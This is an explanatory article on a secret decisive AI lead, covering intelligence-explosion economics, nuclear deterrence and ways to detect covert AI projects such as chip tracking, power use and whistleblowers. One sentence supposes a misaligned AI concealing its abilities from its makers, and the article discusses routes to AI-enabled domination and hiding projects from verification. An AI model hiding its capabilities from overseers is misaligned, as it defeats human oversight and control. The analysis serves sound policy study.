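# What happens if one actor secretly gains a decisive lead in AI: strategic instability, scenario planning and the "last invention" wager

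## What is a decisive AI advantage, and what can be secret about it?

A lead in artificial intelligence (AI) is secret if rivals do not know that it exists, how large it is or how its holder intends to use it. People who study AI and international security take this possibility seriously because AI may become powerful enough that a large lead would let one state, company or group dominate the rest, and because outsiders may have trouble detecting such a lead.

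Suppose a laboratory's newest system, in its first week of internal tests, finishes research projects that used to take the staff three months. The managers check the results, find them sound, and tell no one. They keep the system in the building and set it to work designing its successor. The company still sells the same products, and its competitors still believe they are a few weeks behind. The same could happen in a government ministry, though different people would want to find out, and they would have different means of doing so.

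Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, about as well as people do it. Superintelligence means AI much better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The exact definitions vary. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, defines AGI as human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, requires a system to match the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. A company could honestly announce AGI under the looser definition while falling far short of the stricter one, and a rival government would have to guess which one the company meant. The system in the example may be neither AGI nor superintelligence, because it does research very quickly but might still be very bad at negotiating.

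Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. The managers control the advantage it gives them only to the extent that the system does what they want, since a powerful but misaligned system would not serve anyone in their organization.

### Decisive, as opposed to large

The usual term for this kind of lead, "decisive strategic advantage", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), he defined it as "a level of technological and other advantages" sufficient for "complete world domination", and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum adopt his wording. Under this definition, a state that could dominate the world but chooses not to still has the advantage.

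Whether an advantage is decisive also depends on who the rivals are. EA Forum's short reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have been enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It adds that domination may be a much higher bar than the power to destroy, since the holder may also have to be safe from every present and future attack. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) uses an even stricter definition, which requires effective countermeasures against every possible move by the holder's opponents. On that reading, a country that could win any war but would lose two cities doing so does not have a decisive advantage.

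It is unclear whether anyone has ever met even Bostrom's looser test. The obvious candidate is the United States in the first years after 1945, when it alone had atomic bombs. Members of an online reading group on Bostrom's book debated this case in the thread *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014). One thought that the United States could have bombed Soviet cities, built more bombs while the Soviet Union was off balance, and dominated the world. Another replied that the Soviet Union had just survived losing much of its army and most of its manufacturing to Germany, that American bombers would have had to get past a good air force, and that Stalin would probably have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe. KatjaGrace added that the United States was already a large fraction of the world, and that a small group with the same bombs would have had a much harder time. These are amateur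 guesses about a hypothetical war, but the objection seems strong, because a country can be the only owner of the most powerful weapon of its age and still have too few of them to dominate other countries.

Most leads in technology are modest and short-lived. One firm has a better product for a while and makes money, and then the others catch up. Many analysts expect AI to follow this pattern. CNAS argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance. The state that had it would need to apply it to specific valuable tasks, more cheaply than it could do them by other means, and would sometimes fail. CSET's *Artificial Intelligence in Competition*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly argues that winning the AI race guarantees no economic, social or military benefit if the winner has no plan for using its lead.

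Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, describe an opposing view they call the dominance doctrine. Its proponents expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems that do AI research drive rapid AI progress, and think whoever enters it first, even by a little, will gain a lead that others can never close. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how fast AI would advance. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, point out that if military gains from AI came gradually, other states could build their own systems and keep rough parity, or interfere before the leader finished. Only an extremely rapid leap would leave them no time to do either.

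Katzke and Futerman write about a decisive *military* advantage, which is narrower than Bostrom's idea because his "other advantages" can include wealth and persuasion. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) raises the possibility that a project could gain control through propaganda and manipulation without attacking anyone, or could use AI workers to build an economic lead large enough to convert into lasting control. CNAS lists economic growth and influence over the world's information alongside new weapons among the ways AGI could shift power. A country whose firms did most of the world's office work at a tenth of the usual cost could dictate many terms to other countries without using military force.

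Even a great military advantage may not be decisive. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) distinguish two levels of advantage. A cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure would give its owner sweeping power but leave the victim's nuclear deterrent intact. A "strategic monopoly", as they call it, would also upend the nuclear balance and leave rivals subject to the holder's will.

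### Why nuclear weapons mark the line

A nuclear-armed state can be fairly safe from war without being able to win one, but it needs a second-strike capability, which is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first attack.

Suppose a country has 300 warheads. A surprise attack that destroys 95 percent of them leaves 15, enough to devastate 15 cities, and one that destroys 99 percent still leaves 3. An attack therefore makes sense only if the attacker is confident beforehand that it will be practically perfect. This is why governments put warheads on submarines, move missiles around on trucks and bury others under concrete. Katzke and Futerman argue that even if the United States could expect to win a full-scale war against China, the prospect of losing one large American city is enough to deter it.

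Strategic stability is a condition in which no rival gains by attacking first or by rushing to arm. When two states can both retaliate, each has little to gain by attacking first. If one loses that ability, both have a reason to hurry, the stronger to strike while it can and the weaker to fire its missiles before it loses them. The United States and the Soviet Union endorsed the idea of strategic stability in a joint statement in 1990, which Katzke and Futerman describe as the only formal agreement on the subject so far. They agreed to reduce the incentives for a first nuclear strike by giving priority to weapons that an enemy could not reliably destroy.

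An AI lead would threaten this arrangement if it reduced the surviving warheads in the example from 15 to none. Amadori and colleagues list the means that proponents of the dominance doctrine have in mind, including missile defences good enough to end mutual assured destruction and cyberattacks that completely disable an enemy's capacity to retaliate. No one has shown that any AI system could do these things. Katzke and Futerman say they assume a decisive military advantage without arguing for it, because they want to show what would follow if the advocates of a race were right. Even if that assumption is false, a government that believes its deterrent is about to fail will act on that belief.

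### What can be secret, and who can hold the secret

Outsiders may not know that a project exists, how capable its systems are, or what whoever holds the lead intends to do with them. The holder may be a state, a company, or a faction inside either. These three kinds of secret and three kinds of holder make nine combinations, which call for quite different remedies.

In a covert project, a state develops AI, usually on chips it has not declared, and hides the project's existence from other states. It might register the data centre as a weather-forecasting facility. Its rivals would have to look for the project using satellites, electricity records and spies. Katzke and Futerman consider secrecy on the scale that superintelligence would require "likely impossible".

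A state can hide its AI system's capability more easily than the project itself. Other states may know where the data centre is without knowing whether the system inside is a decent programmer or a better planner than any general staff. Satellite photographs can't show the difference, so someone has to test the system or steal the test results. The owner may also be unsure, as CNAS allows for the possibility that AGI's emergence will be "neither discrete nor observable". Even if a state reveals both the project and its capability, its neighbours may remain as worried as before. It may sincerely say that the system is for cancer research and missile defence, but neither the state nor an inspector can prove what its next government will want.

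A company with customers and investors can hardly conceal that it builds AI, but it can conceal one line of work, such as ten engineers with a new training method, and regulators then do not know what to ask about. Capability is the natural thing for a company to keep secret, because the company can use a system internally before releasing it to the public, or without ever releasing it. This practice is called internal deployment. The laboratory at the start of this section is an example, and its own government may know as little about its system as any foreign government does. Segal notes in *The AI Balance of Power*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, that insight into the strengths and weaknesses of models is found mainly in the leading laboratories.

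A company can also hide its intentions. It might promise customers access to its best system and secretly decide to keep that system for its own research and trading. In the reading group's 2014 discussion, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagined a company going from 0.01 percent of the world's resources to 90 percent because its specialty had suddenly become the most valuable thing in the world. He thought this was not too likely, and even less likely if people communicated clearly about what was coming. He also expected that governments would confiscate a dominant firm's assets rather than let it take everyone else's, in which case a company's secret lead could suddenly pass to a state.

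A faction deceives its own side first. A few engineers might run an unauthorised training job on another team's budget, which the company's accountants would need to catch. The head of a state programme might show ministers test results from a deliberately weakened version of the system, so ministers need their own testers. Or a group of officials might secretly make the system obey them over the elected government, while everyone else knows what the system is and how capable it is. An arms-control treaty would do little about that last case, since the state could still be keeping all its promises to other countries. Katzke and Futerman argue that a system powerful enough to give a state the upper hand internationally would also give its controllers unprecedented power at home, and that a race makes this worse by pushing development into secrecy.

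In Bostrom's scheme, an AI system could itself hold the decisive advantage. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of his argument, lists computers alongside human beings and governments among the contestants he considers. A misaligned system that concealed its abilities from its makers would have a secret lead over them.

### The position in late 2026

American companies, most prominently OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the leading systems, and Chinese developers are months behind. An opinion article of April 2026, The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, put the gap at two to three months, down from more than a year, and counted over 700 million downloads of the open Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Its estimate of the gap may be biased, since a small gap supports its argument that US export controls on chips are failing. Comparisons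 of models can also cover only those that outsiders can test. The hardware gap was much wider. According to Segal, the United States had about 75 percent of the world's AI computing-cluster performance in May 2025, and China had 15 percent. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win the AI race, and an executive order that November likened the task to the Manhattan Project. A hostile commentary in Common Dreams (2026) quotes President Trump's remark of 13 September 2026: "Whoever wins AI wins." It is less certain that China is running the same race. CNAS finds that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but has not become the guiding aim it is in Silicon Valley.

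The two governments have also begun to talk. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the statements of September 2026, in which the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", the Chinese State Council announced an "AI Dialogue", and both announced a channel for reporting incidents. Trump calls AI in general "super intelligence", so the title does not refer to superintelligence as defined above. On 10 November, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump and President Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi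 asked for coordination to keep AI under human control, and Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports Bessent's account that both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision an AI makes. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) went further and reported an agreement on guardrails, but gave no terms. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and Beijing objected. The September statements provide for exchanging views and reporting incidents, but neither government promises in them to declare its projects or reveal how capable its systems are.

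## How could a lead in AI become decisive?

A lead of a few months becomes decisive only if several things happen in turn. AI systems have to speed up AI research, and the faster progress has to turn those months into a large gap in capability. The leader then has to convert that capability into weapons or wealth, and finally overcome states that can answer an attack with nuclear missiles. Advocates and critics of an AI race disagree about each of these steps, and the evidence is uneven. Economists have begun to measure how much AI helps AI researchers, but there are only arguments, not data, about what a superintelligence could do to nuclear-armed submarines.

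### When AI does the AI research

AI improves partly because laboratories buy more chips and partly because they write better software. Software progress is usually measured by algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a laboratory can train a system as good as last year's with half the computing power. Once AI systems can do the research themselves, a doubling also lets the same chips run about twice as many AI researchers, so the next improvement comes sooner. This loop, called recursive self-improvement, would drive an intelligence explosion.

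The loop may also slow down, because researchers find the easy improvements first. Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought and his co-authors compare these two effects using a number, r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. If r is above 1, progress accelerates without more chips or people.

In the simplest version, twice as many researchers work twice as fast. If the first doubling of efficiency takes six months and r is 2, the next doubling takes about 4.2 months, the one after that takes 3, and the whole infinite series takes about 20 months. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes six months. If r is 0.7, the second takes 8 months and the third 11. Efficiency could not actually become infinite, and r would fall as the software approached its limits.

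Even a loop that fades could matter. The blog post *Unbundling the intelligence explosion* cites a calculation in which r is only 0.7, yet AI makes 3.5 years' worth of progress in the first year after it takes over all AI research. Full automation adds an enormous workforce at once, so the first year can be very productive even if later years are less so.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show how to estimate r from past data by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. The estimates they collect for efficiency range from 1.5-fold a year for the main stage of training small models to tenfold for the whole process of building a system, with several close to threefold. Staff at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold. If research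 effort tripled each year, a threefold gain in efficiency would make r equal to 1, and a tenfold gain would make it about 2.1. If effort grew as fast as the stock of chips, the threefold gain would make r 0.92. The historical figures therefore don't settle whether r is above or below 1.

The most common objection is that researchers have to test their ideas, and tests use chips. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the company Mechanize and one of the sceptics quoted in *RSI Is the New AGI*, points to bottlenecks in data and computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 10 percent of its research computing for final training runs and 90 percent for experiments. If a laboratory had a million AI researchers but no new chips, the researchers would wait a long time to run their experiments. Suppose research effort depends equally on researchers and on chips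 for experiments. Doubling the researchers alone then raises effort by only 41 percent, which is half a doubling, so r would have to exceed 2 for the loop to accelerate. Nobody knows whether an equal split is right. Cunningham and colleagues found only one attempt to measure how well researchers can substitute for experiments, and they describe it as inconclusive.

Some parts of the work may also be hard to automate. Suppose training a system involves two equally expensive processes, and AI can improve only one. Making that process ten times cheaper cuts the total cost by 45 percent, and further improvements to it can never cut the total by more than 50 percent. Progress would come in a spurt and then stall until AI learned to improve the other process. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts a similar pattern across the whole field, with models becoming central to AI development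 but extra agents increasingly repeating one another's work, and progress closer to linear than explosive.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts AI systems on a single scale. They calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Using reports of how much AI helps engineers, they roughly estimate that each point has added about 9 percent since coding agents appeared, though they think the figure has been rising. Anthropic has reported no sustained twofold acceleration in its own progress, but a company could gain on its competitors with much less acceleration than that.

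The 9 percent figure is tentative. Two of the paper's authors work at METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, and in a published note (METR, 2026) they call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates what would follow if AI took over all software research and 5 percent of the research in other sectors. The result is a singularity, meaning growth without limit, within six years. Basil Halperin co-wrote both papers, and their results are compatible because the first estimates how much AI helps researchers today, while the second assumes that it has replaced software researchers altogether.

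An acceleration could also stay narrow. AI might become very good at optimising training code, where a computer can check each result quickly, while improving slowly at weapons design or diplomacy. Cunningham and colleagues include this possibility in their model. A laboratory in that position would measure explosive progress internally, but the balance of power might hardly move.

### What a lead in months becomes

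*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, uses an estimate that the efficiency of AI software now doubles about every six months, and that automating AI research could cut the doubling time to one or two months.

Imagine that laboratory A automates its research six months before laboratory B does, and that A's software is twice as efficient as B's on that day. If A's software then doubles in efficiency every month, it will be 64 times as efficient as B's on the day B automates its own research, even though A is still exactly six months ahead. The table gives the leader's efficiency advantage for leads of different lengths.

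| Lead | Doubling every 6 months | Doubling every 2 months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 times | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| 3 months | 1.4 times | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| 6 months | 2 times | 8 times | 64 times |
| 12 months | 4 times | 64 times | 4,096 times |

If China is two to three months behind, as The Cipher Brief estimates, the United States would be at most 1.4 times as efficient at today's pace of improvement, and four to eight times as efficient if efficiency doubled every month. This advantage is multiplied by any lead in chips. A country with eight times the efficiency and five times the chips, roughly the ratio of American to Chinese computing power in Segal's figures, could do 40 times as much AI work.

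Software that is 64 times as efficient is roughly equivalent to having 64 times the chips, which might produce a far better strategist or only many more copies of a mediocre one. B will also have A's present system in six months, so A has to use its advantage before then. Karl Mueller of RAND, in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), assumes that integrating AGI widely into economies and armed forces would take more than a few years. If he is right, a rival six months behind would have its own AGI long before the leader had finished rearming. This is the main reason to think that a close rival prevents the leader from gaining a decisive advantage.

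B can also steal A's software. Mueller suggests that China might be content to follow closely, let the Americans reach AGI first, spy on them, and then use the technology better than they do. If B copied A's newest software every two months while A's efficiency doubled monthly, B would never trail by more than a factor of four. If B needed another month to get each copy running, it could trail by a factor of eight. Stealing software would not relieve a shortage of chips, and a leader that expected theft would presumably guard its software more closely.

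Ideas also spread without espionage. Segal notes that China trains close to half of the world's top-tier AI researchers, although the United States attracts the most talented ones, so many people with valuable know-how could work for either side. An OpenAI paper lists the ways AI spreads among the factors most likely to affect international security, because they determine how fast an advantage erodes. Governments can partly influence this. *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* notes that American export controls can make it harder or easier for China to catch up, and that even a partial Chinese investment raises the odds that China will follow closely behind or unexpectedly close the gap.

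### Turning capability into power

Analysts have paid far more attention to whether AGI is achievable than to how it would change the contest between the United States and China, as CNAS remarked when it promoted Jacob Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI*. Stokes tries to trace how either country might gain or lose power. He is cautious about assuming that AGI would automatically bring dominance, which fits the military evidence quite well.

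Mueller lists, without endorsing them, four powers that enthusiasts expect AGI to give a state: weapons and cyberattacks that nobody can defend against, defences that nobody can penetrate, explosive economic growth, and propaganda good enough to reprogram a rival's politics.

Cyber operations are probably the most plausible of the military routes, because software does not have to be manufactured in a factory. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, thinks AGI might find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems far better than people can, but he doubts that this would leave an enemy defenceless. Russia had strong reasons to use its full cyber arsenal against Ukraine and did not disable Ukrainian society, and an attacker has no reliable way into a system that its owner has physically cut off from all networks. The Russian example concerns human hackers,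 so it is weak evidence about AGI. In another chapter of the same volume (Kreps et al.), the political scientist James Fearon accepts that a state might gain a large advantage in conventional war, at least for a while, if it could repair its own systems and disable its enemy's command networks at the same time, though he does not know whether this is realistic.

AGI could make better battlefield decisions than human commanders, and make them faster. Weisiger argues that neither advantage is as large as it sounds. Competent enemies avoid being predictable, so even a perfect strategist sometimes loses. In 1940 Germany deceived France about where its main attack would come and won, but if the French and British generals had understood sooner, they could have surrounded the attacking army. An AGI might have identified this plan as the best one available, but it would still have been a gamble.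 Supply limits the advantage of speed. In Ukraine each side has answered the other's drones with jamming and simple nets, and machines do not last long under heavy fire. An army of very fast drones can therefore fight only as long as its factories replace them.

The two camps differ mainly over factories. Fearon points out that a brilliant design for a drone swarm still requires production lines, training and thousands of small decisions by people who disagree with one another. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gives the opposing view in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects AI to solve robotics, after which robot factories would multiply and produce millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. Weisiger's point about supply loses most of its force if robots can build more robot factories without much human help.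 Otherwise, an actor with a software lead would still have to wait for factories to be built by ordinary means.

Aschenbrenner also thinks that growth rates could reach tens of percent a year, and that within a decade at most the leaders' economies would dwarf those of the countries behind them. Compound growth would produce such a gap if the rates differed enough. If two economies start at the same size, and one grows by 30 percent a year while the other grows by 3 percent, the first will be about ten times as large after ten years. The size of the gap after ten years depends only on the ratio between the yearly multiples, here 1.30 divided by 1.03, or about 1.26. A country can therefore fall far behind even while growing very fast. If one economy grows by 150 percent a year and the other by 100 percent, the ratio is 2.5 divided by 2, or 1.25, and after ten years the faster economy is about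 nine times as large, although the slower one has itself grown by a factor of about 1,000.

It is harder to say whether one country could keep growing faster. Sytsma models a leader and a follower that differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have. The leader gets a head start of 3 to 24 months, and then the model runs for 20 years. The gap closes again in about a fifth of the 4,000 runs, while the leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's in roughly half. That second share is 39 to 46 percent with a 3-month head start, depending on how quickly investment responds, and 58 to 62 percent with a 24-month one.

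Those percentages are not probabilities of real outcomes, because they depend on the ranges Sytsma chose for the model's inputs. Most of the ranges are wide, with values drawn evenly from them. One input controls whether a lead in AI quality tends to widen by itself. It does so across more than 60 percent of that input's range, and this part of the range produces 96 percent of the runs that end in a hundredfold gap. The model also assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly and that nobody loses control of it. The model is more useful for what it shows about timing. If the follower waits until the leader is five times richer and then does everything it can to cut off the leader's progress, it prevents the hundredfold gap in 93 percent of the runs where a lead in quality does not tend to widen by itself, but in only 12 percent of the runs where it does.

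Powerful actors can also fail to get the political results they want. Weisiger points out that the United States had ample military strength in Afghanistan and Iraq and still could not impose the governments it preferred. He expects propaganda from an AGI to face a similar problem, since people who suspect that a message comes from a foreign machine may resist it more.

### Defeating nuclear retaliation

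Katzke and Futerman argue that even a rapid leap in capability would not give the leader a decisive military advantage unless the leader could also undermine a nuclear power's ability to credibly threaten retaliation. Fearon thinks this is very unlikely.

Fearon begins with the strategist Thomas Schelling's observation that nuclear weapons were revolutionary because a state could use them to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. Before 1945, a small, poor country could not hold out alone against a determined great power. North Korea has 7 percent of the US population and a minuscule economy, but its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. Making the American economy nine times larger would not change that. Fearon compares old wars between great powers to wrestling matches, which the stronger side tends to win, and nuclear crises to auctions, in which each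 side bids by accepting a higher risk of catastrophe. The weaker country can win the auction if it cares more about the outcome.

To escape this situation, the leader would need a practically perfect first strike or defence. A first strike would have to find and hit every submarine, mobile launcher, aircraft and buried stockpile at about the same time. If it took 1,000 independent steps and each worked 99.9 percent of the time, the whole strike would succeed only 37 percent of the time. The attacker would not know its actual odds, because nobody can rehearse such a war under real conditions, and Fearon doubts that AGI could estimate them reliably. Disabling the enemy's communications would probably gain the attacker only some time, and it would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

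The defender can make things harder for an attacker quite cheaply by adding decoys, choosing routes at random, cutting command systems off from networks, and issuing printed code tables. If AGI made the oceans transparent, Russia could put missile submarines in Lake Baikal and the United States could put them in Lake Superior. A state facing a perfect missile shield could instead smuggle small bombs into the enemy's cities, perhaps along drug-trafficking routes. Russia's worries about American missile defence seem to have contributed to its development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that travels long distances by itself. Fearon concedes that such countermeasures are expensive and that some are themselves dangerous.

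His argument has limits, which he mostly acknowledges. He asks what AGI could not do, given the laws of physics and the unpredictability of complicated events, because no policy could work against an AGI imagined to have unlimited powers. But he admits he doesn't know what anyone could do about an AGI that could brainwash or blackmail the people who control the weapons. He rightly adds that the same capability would cause problems far beyond nuclear war.

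A rival may also fail to respond in time. Fearon expects a state that sees its deterrent weakening to respond, at a speed that depends on its politics and bureaucracy, but a state that doesn't know about its rival's AI has no particular reason to respond. Large nuclear powers would still have some protection, because submarines already at sea don't depend on a warning about AI and the leader would still be unable to test its plan. A secret lead would probably be most dangerous to a country that has a small arsenal and few places to hide it, and doesn't know that it needs more.

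## Could a state hide a large AI project?

Governments have hidden very large weapons programmes before, though seldom from everyone. The Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945, employed more than 100,000 people. At its peak it cost 0.4 percent of American GDP, which *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) puts at about $122 billion today. Most of its workers did not know what they were making, and Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945. Soviet intelligence knew much more. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Moscow a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the Soviet Union tested a close copy in 1949. Even without a spy's help, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed in 1942 that American scientists had stopped publishing papers on nuclear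 fission, and he wrote to Stalin about it.

The Soviet Union hid its biological weapons programme for longer. It joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons and came into force in 1975, but kept developing them on a huge scale, largely through Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. The convention did not provide for inspections. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected the truth, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found that explanation plausible. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989.

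For ten years after the leak, the Americans had good reason to be suspicious but no proof. Much of the equipment would also have suited a vaccine factory. Data centres are similarly ambiguous, because a building full of AI chips might run a weather model, a chatbot or the most powerful AI in the world. But the chips are hard to make and use a lot of electricity, so foreign intelligence services at least have something to look for.

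### Following the chips

A covert AI project needs chips, power, cooling, researchers and algorithms. Chips probably leave the best records. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) points out that only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories can produce them, including TSMC's in Taiwan, Intel's in the United States and SMIC's in China. An investigator can compare the number of chips the factories shipped with the number in known data centres, and ask where any missing chips went.

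Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider tracking chips more reliable than searching for secret data centres, partly because developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites. An agency that looked only for enormous buildings could miss a project housed in several medium-sized ones, but the project would still need the same number of chips.

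The records have large gaps, as the smuggling of American chips into China shows. The United States has restricted exports of its advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90 percent confidence that chips equal in computing power to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s reached China despite the restrictions through the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's AI computing power and 3 percent of the world's.

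Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. It first added up the chips reported as diverted or missing in indictments and press investigations, which come to about 282,000 H100e. Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of them. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware, and Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Most of these allegations remain unproven, and in the Supermicro indictment, prosecutors explicitly claim only that $510 million worth of servers reached China.

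Epoch AI therefore discounts the allegations, then scales up the result to account for undetected smuggling. It has to guess how much goes undetected, and assumes that investigators detect between 10 and 80 percent of diverted chips, most likely around 25 percent, based partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. If they detect 80 percent, the true volume is 1.25 times the detected volume, and if they detect 10 percent, it is ten times. This method gives a median estimate of 530,000.

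The second method starts inside China, where selling these chips is legal and sellers talk to reporters. Multiplying the likely number of sellers by the likely sales of each gives a median of 700,000. The two medians are close, which is somewhat reassuring because the methods use mostly different evidence. The first relies mainly on the Supermicro indictment and the reporting about Megaspeed, and the second on journalists' accounts of the Chinese market. Both methods leave wide ranges around their medians.

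A government that wanted to secretly train a leading AI system on smuggled chips would have to gather them from many sellers, many of whom handle only a few dozen or a few hundred at a time. Still, the United States can evidently lose track of large numbers of chips, even from a supply chain it watches closely. Chips that China makes itself are harder to track, since Chinese factories don't have to show their shipping records to anyone abroad.

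Buyers also leave paperwork. According to The Decoder, Bloomberg found plans for 39 data centres in Xinjiang and Qinghai to use more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips. The project documents listed the chips but not how the owners meant to get them. Nobody had tried very hard to hide these commercial plans, so they are weak evidence of how much paperwork a military project would leave.

### Power, heat and construction

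An eight-chip H100 server draws about 10.2 kilowatts, according to Berg and Ho. A project with 100,000 H100s would need 12,500 of these servers, which would draw about 128 megawatts before cooling, or roughly 2 percent of New York City's average use. That is less than a tenth of one percent of the generating capacity of a large grid such as Texas's, which has about 155 gigawatts. National electricity statistics would therefore not reveal such a project. Readings from a single substation might, because a town that suddenly uses an extra 130 megawatts day and night must have gained a smelter, a data centre or something equally large.

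A project big enough to overtake the whole industry would be far more conspicuous. Berg and Ho calculate that if the US government pooled the country's AI chips, it could have about 27 million H100e by the end of 2027. The chips would use 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average consumption and about the capacity of the world's largest nuclear plant. Katzke and Futerman call it "likely impossible" to keep a superintelligence project secret, and their claim is most convincing at this scale.

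As chips become more efficient, a project of any given size uses less power and is easier to miss. Berg and Ho's figures imply about 270 watts per H100e, partly because they expect newer chips to do more computing for the same power and partly because they assume the chips are idle much of the time. At that rate, 500,000 H100e would draw about 137 megawatts, only slightly more than 100,000 H100s draw now at full load. An agency that learned in 2025 to recognise a suspicious site by its electricity use would have to keep revising what it counts as suspicious.

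Practically all of this electricity turns into heat, which has to leave the building through fans, cooling towers or water. A building disguised as a warehouse but giving off 130 megawatts of heat would stand out in infrared satellite images. Ordinary photographs are most useful during construction, when analysts can see trenches, transformers and rows of cooling units from above. That period may be short, since Elon Musk's company xAI built its Colossus cluster in just over four months.

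*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines the extreme case of a seabed cluster with computing power equal to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Such a cluster would need 150 to 200 megawatts. The Chinese company Highlander already runs small commercial data centres at sea, and its newest, off Shanghai, was operating at 2.3 megawatts in May 2026.

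In most open coastal water, satellites would probably not detect the heat, because it would warm the surface by less than the natural variation of 0.3 to 0.5 degrees. A listening buoy might pick up the transformers' hum, at 100 or 120 hertz, from 5 to 20 kilometres away. But ships' generators, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same pitch, so the sound would reveal only that there was electrical equipment in the area. Identifying it would take sonar or a survey vehicle.

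The chances of detection are much better during construction. Teague and colleagues count about 60 cable-laying ships in the world, of which perhaps 20 to 30 could lay the heavy power cables, and these ships normally broadcast their positions. Repairs would also attract attention. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. If failures rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one every half hour. Some failures require a technician to unplug a part or clean dust off a cable by hand, which would be very difficult under 35 metres of water. Teague and colleagues conclude that a state trying to hide a project would more likely choose a site on land.

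### People and ideas

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists eight ways to find or deter covert projects and puts whistleblowers first. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, and he is looking for ways to enforce one. He suggests rewards modelled on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's program, which gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties collected and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. Informants might also need asylum for their families.

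The chance that a large secret project is exposed depends heavily on how likely each person is to expose it. If 500 people work on a project and each independently has a 0.1 percent chance of exposing it in a given year, the chance that somebody does is 39 percent in the first year and over 99 percent within ten years. Biopreparat's record suggests that 0.1 percent may be far too high for a police state. If 30,000 people worked in the Soviet programme for the 15 years before Pasechnik defected, there was one decisive defection in 450,000 person-years, although most of those people knew too little to be of much use to a foreign government. At that rate, a project with 500 people would have about a 1 percent chance of exposure in ten years. The true ten-year figure for an AI project could be almost anywhere between 1 and 99 percent, and would depend on whether its scientists could travel.

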